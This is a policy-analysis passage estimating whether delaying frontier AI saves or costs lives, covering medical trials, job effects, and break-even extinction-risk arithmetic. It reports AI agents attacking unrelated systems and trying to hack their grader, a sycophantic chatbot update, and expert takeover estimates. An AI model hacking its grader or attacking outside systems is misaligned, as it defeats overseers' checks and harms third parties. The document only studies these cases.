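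Suppose existing tools could cure single diseases in old people, but only superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. By the earlier estimates of healthy years, even a 1 percent chance of defeating aging would be worth more than all those cures. If superintelligence could delay aging by only 20 years, that would still be worth about five times as much as the cures.

### Which slowdowns delay the most

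A slowdown causes the fewest deaths if it begins after AI can do the work of top medical researchers. A one-year hold at that point would cause far fewer deaths than getting such AI a year late, because the existing AI would continue doing medical research. The hold would delay only the treatments that this AI couldn't develop.

| Kind of slowdown | Medical work that could continue | Likely delay cost |
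|---|---|---|
| Waits of a few weeks between frontier models | Nearly all of it | Small |
| Several years' hold at the level of top researchers | Research by many expert-level AIs | Small, unless defeating aging needs superintelligence |
| Several years' halt at today's level | Use of existing models and new specialized systems | Large if AI would soon have matched top researchers |
| Long halt with a low computing limit for all models | Use of existing models and small new systems | Largest |

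Exempting medical models would reduce the harm from a computing limit, but the exemption would have to exclude models that could also design dangerous viruses. A halt at today's level would do less harm if governments used the time to get existing AI into clinics and speed up trials. Utah's experience suggests that this would take deliberate effort, since even a cautious test of AI prescription refills took more than seven months to get past its first phase.

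## Whether faster development helps more than it harms in the next few years

Slowing frontier AI development would postpone the harms of new systems along with their benefits, so even someone who sees no risk of extinction should count only the difference between the two against delay. Suppose a new medical chatbot would save 10,000 lives a year and cause 4,000 deaths through bad advice. Releasing it a year late would then lead to a net 6,000 more deaths. If the developers use that year to fix a fault behind a quarter of the 4,000 deaths, the delay saves 1,000 lives every year after release and makes up for the 6,000 deaths after six years. But if they would have fixed the fault within a year of release anyway, the delay saves no lives to offset those deaths.

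### Benefits in controlled trials

Some of the best evidence of benefits in rich countries comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, two radiologists read each mammogram for half the women, as usual. For the other half, AI rated the images and sent most to a single radiologist. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths.

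Chatbots have helped doctors less. In a 2024 trial, 50 American doctors worked through written case histories, half of them with GPT-4. Those with the chatbot scored 76 percent for their reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, which was no clear difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 percent. Using AI may also erode doctors' skills. Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28 percent of bowel examinations before the clinics introduced AI to help spot them. Afterward, they found such growths in 22 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes may explain the drop.

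Researchers at Dartmouth College gave their own mental health chatbot, Therabot, to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety. The effect on depression was about 0.85 standard deviations compared with the waiting list, so the average user did better than roughly 80 percent of the people still waiting. However, almost any treatment looks good compared with a waiting list, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong.

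The results in education depend on how people use the AI. In a trial with 194 Harvard physics students, those who worked with an AI tutor learned more than twice as much in a lesson as those in a well-taught class, but the trial covered only two lessons. In a larger American trial, human tutors received advice from an AI, and 66 percent of their pupils mastered a topic, compared with 62 percent of pupils whose tutors had no AI advice. Among nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, those who practiced mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 17 percent worse on an exam without it than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm.

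In a survey in early 2026, 31 percent of French firms that used generative AI said it had already made them more productive (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The survey relied on the firms' own opinions and had no comparison group.

The trials show that existing AI can help people, but they don't measure how much people would lose by waiting a year for a better model.

### Fewer first jobs for young people

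The harm with the most data is that young people may find it harder to get a first job. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US records from the payroll company ADP and found that, between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap, and employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

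Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this a description, not an estimate of what AI caused. They point out that the declines are concentrated in jobs where AI does the work instead of assisting the worker, and that the gap remains when they leave out technology companies. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before most people used generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

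In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar drop in hiring but no clear drop in total employment at firms that use AI heavily. Among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires fell by 28 percent in the most exposed jobs and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed from November 2022 to March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. People who already had a permanent job were fairly safe. Young people in exposed jobs also left them less often, so fewer posts opened up for those still looking.

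The Canadian evidence is weaker still. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment of people under 30 grew by about 5 percent from November 2022 to December 2025, with no significant difference between more and less exposed jobs, although the number of young programmers stagnated. A later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting hired in exposed occupations, but it measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

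Remote work is a rival explanation, since managers may not want to train beginners they rarely meet. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study of 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries. The apparent effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappears in that study once remote work is separated out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accounted for remote work, but they still found a gap. Until someone explains why the two results differ, the link between AI and youth hiring is a correlation. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

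*The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians' job prospects, cites a large body of research showing that people who enter a weak job market can earn less for years. Americans who entered the job market during the recession of the early 1980s also died at higher rates in middle age.

Postponing AI by a year would mostly move this harm from one year's graduates to the next. A slower transition could help more. Suppose an occupation has to shrink by 20 percent, and 4 percent of its workers leave each year. If it shrinks over five years without dismissals, employers hire nobody during that time. Over ten years, they can replace half of those who leave. The number of lost openings is the same, but no group of graduates is shut out completely, and students have longer to choose other careers.

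### Suicide and loneliness

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan it, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. By October 2026, the company faced more than a dozen private suits over various harms, and eight state attorneys general had followed Florida in suing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

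These are allegations, and even a verdict against OpenAI would not show how many people chatbots harm or help overall. About 1.2 billion people use AI. At the world's average suicide rate, more than 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered that number by 1 percent, the change would be about 1,000 deaths a year, too few to be visible in national statistics. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that more than a million people a week had ChatGPT conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the quality of its replies could matter a great deal.

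More time before release can prevent some bad replies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some of the company's testers had sensed a problem, but the company released the update anyway. Other faults appear only after millions of people have used a chatbot for months, so delaying its release would not reveal them.

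The evidence on whether AI companions reduce loneliness is mixed. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33 percent had used AI as a companion. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, though about 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. This may be because lonely people are more likely to turn to a chatbot. In experiments at Harvard Business School, a short conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT with nearly 1,000 people, those who used a chatbot most ended up lonelier, but they chose how much to use it, so the chatbot may not have been the cause.

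Experiments have shown that AI companions provide short-term relief, but the evidence that they cause long-term harm is only correlational. Slowing frontier AI development would have little effect on either, because existing models already make convincing companions.

### Help with biological weapons

AI could also help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a safe test of this, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The others had only the internet.

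Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People with AI got further on average, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

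Overall, the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear effect on how many people completed the core tasks. But only nine people completed them, too few for the trial to have detected a moderate effect. The trial also did not test what a trained biologist could do with AI, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those tested.

Extra time could reduce this danger. Companies that sell DNA could learn to check every order for dangerous sequences, and governments could stockpile masks and prepare to make vaccines faster. Without these measures, an extra year would only postpone the threat.

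A delay would also help computer security if people used it to secure their systems and make AI agents more reliable. In 2026, AI agents attacked outside targets in several incidents. Unlike the feared bioweapon attacks, these happened, but there were too few to show how much damage to expect.

### Whether a disaster would delay the benefits for longer

Rushing AI development might also slow it down. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), John Thornhill argues that without stronger safeguards, any disaster could provoke public fury and excessive regulation. If he is right, people who want cures soon have a reason to support those safeguards.

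Whether faster development helps more than it harms depends partly on how much it raises the risk of disaster. Suppose that skipping a year of precautions brings AI's benefits a year sooner but makes a disaster more likely, and that a disaster would lead to a ten-year halt. If the chance of disaster rises by ten percentage points, that adds an expected year of delay, which cancels the gain. If it rises by one point, it adds only about five weeks.

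Gene therapy is a common precedent in this debate. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified virus carrying a gene he needed. The FDA found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and it halted the university's gene therapy trials. Investors lost interest in the field, and the United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017.

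The backlash explains only part of that wait. Researchers still started roughly a hundred gene therapy trials a year in the early 2000s. The field also needed safer ways to deliver genes. French doctors reported in 2000 that they had treated babies born without a working immune system, but several of the children later developed leukemia because the treatment had switched on a cancer gene. James Wilson, who had led the research at Pennsylvania, looked for better viruses, and one that his laboratory found is now used in Zolgensma, a treatment for a deadly muscle disease in infants. Stopping the 1999 trial when earlier patients fell ill would have caused little delay and might have saved Gelsinger. That supports taking care at dangerous moments more than it supports slowing a whole field.

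Nuclear power is a mixed precedent too. Orders for new American reactors had already collapsed, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for ending the construction of new reactors in the country. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. France went on building reactors throughout the 1980s.

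Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan fits Thornhill's argument better. The government had recently extended the lives of its reactors, but it closed eight of them within months and the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures caused about 1,100 deaths a year, mainly through air pollution from burning more coal. German reactors had not become any more dangerous. By analogy, a disaster caused by a careless AI company could provoke a backlash in which a careful competitor loses its products too.

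The Fukushima accident, however, happened because a tsunami flooded an old plant whose owner had failed to act on warnings, not because engineers had developed nuclear power too fast. These precedents are good evidence that a disaster can delay benefits for years, but weaker evidence that slower development would have prevented it.

### What a net figure would require

Nobody appears to have calculated whether a year's delay would do more good than harm in the near term. New drugs would hardly affect the answer, since even in the fast case they would not reach patients until two years after advanced AI arrived. The other effects, such as missed first jobs, better mammograms and suicides, are hard to add up because few of the trials measured anything that researchers could easily convert to a common unit such as the quality-adjusted life year.

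Rare disasters could also outweigh everything else. If faster development added a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that killed 20 million people, it would cause 20,000 expected deaths a year, even though the change in risk would be too small for any trial to measure.

The ordinary benefits and harms are easier to measure. Researchers could link people's chatbot use to their health records, with their permission, to see whether heavy users are hospitalized more or less often than similar people who use chatbots less. They would also need to know how much testing before release reduces faults, and how much use after release does. Most importantly, they could compare new models with old ones. Nearly all existing trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, but a slowdown would leave patients with last year's model. A trial that randomly gave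 clinics either last year's model or this year's would directly measure what those patients would lose.

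## How much extinction risk a year of delay must remove

A year of delay breaks even when it lowers extinction risk by enough to save as many people as it loses. Suppose that advanced AI would save everyone who now dies in a year, about 0.75 percent of the population, and that every life counts equally. The delay must then lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.25 percent. More generally,

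break-even risk reduction = yearly death rate × share of deaths AI would prevent

The exact figure is a little lower because a death during the wait counts only if the launch would have succeeded, as in Bostrom's launch rule. At a 20 percent risk of extinction, the figure falls from 0.75 points to 0.6.

### Fewer people saved, or fewer years gained

If AI would prevent a quarter of all deaths, a year of delay needs to lower extinction risk by only 0.19 percentage points to break even. If ordinary medicine would have prevented 10 percent of deaths anyway, AI prevents only another 15 percent, and the break-even falls to 0.11 points. The rough estimates for AI's first decade, in which a one-year delay leads to between 0.5 million and 15 million extra deaths, give a break-even of 0.006 to 0.18 points. Including deaths after that decade would raise both numbers.

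The break-even reduction in extinction risk falls further if we count years of life instead of lives. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person now alive. An 80-year-old cured of one disease might gain six years at 70 percent quality, or 4.2 healthy years, about a tenth as much. If AI prevented a quarter of deaths, each with this gain, the break-even would be 0.02 percentage points.

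The break-even rises again if AI makes lives very long. Someone who dies just before a treatment that would have given them 1,400 years loses far more than 4.2 years, but extinction would take the same 1,400 years from everyone else. The two kinds of death are equally bad again, and the break-even returns to 0.75 points. It stays near 0.7 even if the treatment reaches only a quarter of people in each age group, because almost all the years at stake belong to that quarter. Two people who agree about everything except whether AI will defeat aging can therefore differ nearly fortyfold about how much a year of delay must reduce extinction risk.

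### A forum argument about acceptable rates

In 2025, three people in an online forum discussed how much risk they would accept to get advanced AI a year sooner, and between them proposed four rates. They were apparently Barnett, Ryan Greenblatt (chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research), and Oliver Habryka (who runs LessWrong). The table converts each rate into expected deaths, assuming that a catastrophe would kill everyone now alive.

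| Risk accepted per year gained | Expected deaths | Whose rate it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | Roughly what Barnett thinks common sense supports |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | Greenblatt's own rate, all things considered |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | Habryka's guess at what society would endorse |
| 0.002% | 164,000 | Greenblatt's own rate if deaths are the only cost of delay |

Barnett based his figure on how people spend their money. They spend heavily on health care and medical research and very little on preventing existential catastrophes. He added that if people cared much about distant generations, the American government would have less debt, households would save more and birth rates would not be falling so sharply. Greenblatt replied that he hadn't meant distant generations. He thinks people want their children to grow up and live normal lives, and care much less about deaths in old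 age.

Greenblatt also pointed out that very little money goes to research on aging, which by Barnett's own test implies that people care little about dying of it. He used the yearly death rate of Americans in their 30s, which he put at 0.25 percent, as a rough guide to the deaths people most want to prevent. He then halved it to roughly 0.1 percent to allow for people's greater concern for children. Barnett answered that much ordinary medical research is about the diseases of old age, and that campaigns against smoking also slow aging, though they aren't described that way. He predicted that most people would pay a great deal for an aging treatment that worked.

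Greenblatt mostly accepted this, but guessed that people would still care five to ten times as much about saving children and younger adults as about letting people live to 130. Dividing 0.75 by five to ten gives 0.08 to 0.15, which is close to his figure for common sense. But spending is weak evidence for either of them, because people spend little on dangers they have barely heard of.

Greenblatt based his own rate of 0.1 percent on a different assumption, that the United States was already acting strongly against the danger and so had already delayed AI for many years. Each further year would then carry a roughly 1 percent chance of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, after which someone might build AI under worse conditions. If half of these shocks raised the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, for instance, an extra year of waiting would add 0.1 points of risk. The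 delay would have to remove at least that much risk in other ways to leave people as safe as before.

Without such shocks, Greenblatt would accept only 0.002 percent. The share of people who die each year, 0.7 percent, is about 350 times as high, so he treats an existential catastrophe as about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. He describes himself as mostly longtermist, and only someone who gives great weight to future generations would arrive at a figure that low.

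Habryka said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly took a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner. Greenblatt agreed, but said that governments don't yet take AGI seriously, and that they seem to tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce. He also suspected that people judge the same trade differently depending on where they start, so adding 0.1 percent of risk to gain a year may seem worse than refusing to wait a year to remove that risk. Habryka accepted Greenblatt's figure as sensible once Greenblatt explained that it included outside shocks, so the two had mostly been answering different questions.

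The highest rate is 500 times the lowest, but even the highest justifies a long delay for someone who thinks that the risk is high and that more time would reduce it. In a related discussion, a commenter who was probably also Greenblatt argued that a rate of 1 percent a year would justify waiting about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI. During that time, people could use AI at or slightly below the level of top experts, which might prevent many of the deaths that a delay would otherwise cause. He thought there was only about a 7 percent chance that society would be at least as careful as this rate would justify.

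Habryka objected to the 1 percent rate because a society that kept accepting it would probably die out within a century. The reply was that people would not have to keep taking that risk, because once they had got through the arrival of powerful AI, they would probably never again have to choose between human control of the future and much longer lives.

Habryka also said that if AGI were more than 50 years away, most people now alive would die of aging first, so someone who cared only about today's population should rush toward AGI as long as the extinction risk was below about 50 percent. He used a table from ChatGPT in which 49 percent of today's population dies within 30 years, but the true share is closer to 25 percent. Waiting 30 years for perfectly safe AI would therefore save more people now alive than launching at once with an extinction risk above about 25 percent.

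### If waiting made AI no safer

When every life counts equally, a delay that removes no risk always does more harm than good, because some people die waiting for advanced AI and nobody is saved. This assumes that people will eventually launch it, but they might prefer never to.

Greenblatt considered a case where building powerful AI would kill 70 percent of people in expectation, no matter how long it was delayed. He thinks someone with ordinary moral views who cared only about people alive now would then delay forever. He guesses that the threshold for this choice is 5 to 20 percent expected deaths, and perhaps much lower, since most people dislike risk. He would be unhappy with an endless delay himself, because he wants humanity to have a long future.

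His range looks reasonable if AI adds only a modest amount to people's lives. The average person has about 40 years left, so never launching gives people more years of life if

(1 − risk) × (40 + years AI would add) < 40

The highest acceptable risk is about 5 percent if AI would add two years of life, and 20 percent if it would add ten. Bostrom gets a limit of 97 percent by assuming AI would add more than a thousand. Someone who refuses a 20 percent risk may therefore doubt that AI would deliver the medical gains, or may value the years they already expect more than extra ones.

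Another participant asked Barnett whether a pause would be worthwhile even if it only postponed extinction by five years, since everyone would at least get those five years. Barnett agreed that this reasoning would apply to an asteroid, which can only do harm, but said it didn't apply to AI, which could also extend lives.

Which of them is right depends on how much the treatments would extend life. At a 10 percent risk of extinction, waiting a year gives each person an average of 0.1 extra years, because there is a one in ten chance that it postpones everyone's death by a year. If AI would prevent a quarter of deaths by curing single diseases in old people, the same wait loses less than 0.01 years per person, and postponing AI is worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about safety. If AI would let everyone live 1,400 years, the wait loses more than nine years per person, and Barnett is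 right. With the modest treatments, waiting is better at any extinction risk above about 0.8 percent. These figures leave out the higher incomes AI might bring, which would favor launching sooner.

### Current estimates of the risk

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5 percent can't expect any delay to remove the required 0.75 percentage points. If the chance is instead put at 25 percent, a year of delay needs to remove only 3 percent of that risk.

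Several prominent researchers think the risk is large. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He considers current models low-risk, so his worry is mainly about future models.

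At a February 2026 meeting on existential risk, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their average was 34 percent. Most of them work on preventing such a disaster, and people who think the danger is small rarely choose that career. AI researchers in general give lower estimates, with a median of about 5 percent in the survey that Jones cites.

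These estimates cover different events. A takeover might leave many people alive. Greenblatt suggested that, for someone who counts only people now alive, the difference between existential risk and extinction risk could change the calculation by a factor of two. If half of those people would survive the average existential catastrophe, a year of delay would have to remove 1.5 points of existential risk instead of 0.75. Barnett separates violent takeovers, which he considers unlikely, from a peaceful transfer of power to AIs through law and trade, which he thinks would probably be good or at least neutral. He might therefore not be troubled by some outcomes that the people at the meeting count as catastrophes.

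### What a year of delay would buy

Knowing the size of the risk isn't enough to tell how quickly more time would reduce it. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed five-year slowdown could halve the risk, because it would greatly increase the total amount of safety work. That means removing about 13 percent of the remaining risk each year. The first year would lower a 25 percent risk by 3.2 percentage points, a 10 percent risk by 1.3 points and a 1 percent risk by 0.13 points. At that rate, anyone who puts the risk above about 6 percent should favor a first year of delay, even if AI would prevent all deaths. If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, the threshold falls to about 1.5 percent.

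Amodei is more optimistic about a short delay. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because AI models were too weak to deceive people or act in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about how to make later systems safe. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong and how to prevent it, which is why he expects an extra year or two to achieve so much.

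Amodei's main example of what can go wrong is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was slight, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that current methods of controlling AI can fail, and it gives researchers a real failure to study, but it doesn't show that they could fix the problem in a year or two.

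In his second essay on pacing, Amodei says the chance of disaster from building AI isn't fixed but depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make AI more dangerous and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it, and notes that Anthropic could not justify its strategy without that conclusion. Amodei's interest in the conclusion is a reason to want better evidence for it, though it doesn't make the conclusion false.

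Lifland and the AI Futures Project think it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. They don't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to give a superintelligent AI the right goals, even if AI helps with the research. They also think the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required, so a delay long enough to make AI safe would probably need an international agreement. Their computer model estimates how long each proposal would delay dangerous AI, but not how much safer the AI would be when it arrived, so their claim about safety, like Amodei's, is an expert judgment.

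Amodei and Lifland could both be partly right. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes 30 percent of what remains each year. Two years would halve the risk, which fits Amodei's claim that a short delay could greatly reduce it. Getting it down to 1 percent would take more than eight years, which fits Lifland's claim. The first year would remove six percentage points, but the ninth would remove only about a third of a point. Someone who expected AI to prevent all deaths would want to stop waiting after about six years, while someone who expected it to prevent a quarter of them would want to wait nearly ten.

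Barnett doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. In the 2025 exchange, he acknowledged that he had said little to justify this. His best evidence is the history of technologies that became safer through use. That history gives less reason to doubt the value of a slowdown in which people keep using existing models while companies wait to build stronger ones. Barnett also argues that even if a pause did lower the risk of a violent takeover, that risk is already small enough to accept in exchange for the billions of lives that faster AI could save.

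A delay can also add risk. McAleese concludes that postponing superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. War or a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause could change that balance. If a year's delay cut the risk from AI by 0.5 percentage points but added 0.1 points of risk from other causes, only the remaining 0.4 points would count toward the break-even.

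Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a year of delay would remove. The next table shows how many lives a one-year delay would save or lose for a range of possible values. It assumes a population of 8.2 billion and an annual death rate of 0.75 percent, and it counts every life equally. The risk removed is net of any risk the delay adds.

| Extinction risk removed by a year of delay | AI prevents 5% of deaths | AI prevents 25% | AI prevents 50% | AI prevents all |
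|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 2 million lost | 15 million lost | 30 million lost | 61 million lost |
| 0.1 points | 5 million saved | 7 million lost | 23 million lost | 53 million lost |
| 0.2 points | 13 million saved | 1 million saved | 14 million lost | 45 million lost |
| 0.5 points | 38 million saved | 26 million saved | 10 million saved | 21 million lost |
| 1 point | 79 million saved | 67 million saved | 51 million saved | 21 million saved |
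| 2 points | 161 million saved | 149 million saved | 133 million saved | 103 million saved |

Halving a 10 percent risk over five years, as Greenblatt thinks possible, removes an average of one percentage point a year, which is enough for delay to save lives in every column. Halving a 1 percent risk over the same period removes 0.1 points a year, and delay then saves lives only if AI would prevent less than about 13 percent of deaths. If Barnett is right that delay changes almost nothing, the 0.01-point row is closest to his view, and delay loses lives in every column. Counting life-years instead of lives would favor delay more strongly, unless AI stopped aging, because many of the people who die during the delay would be old.
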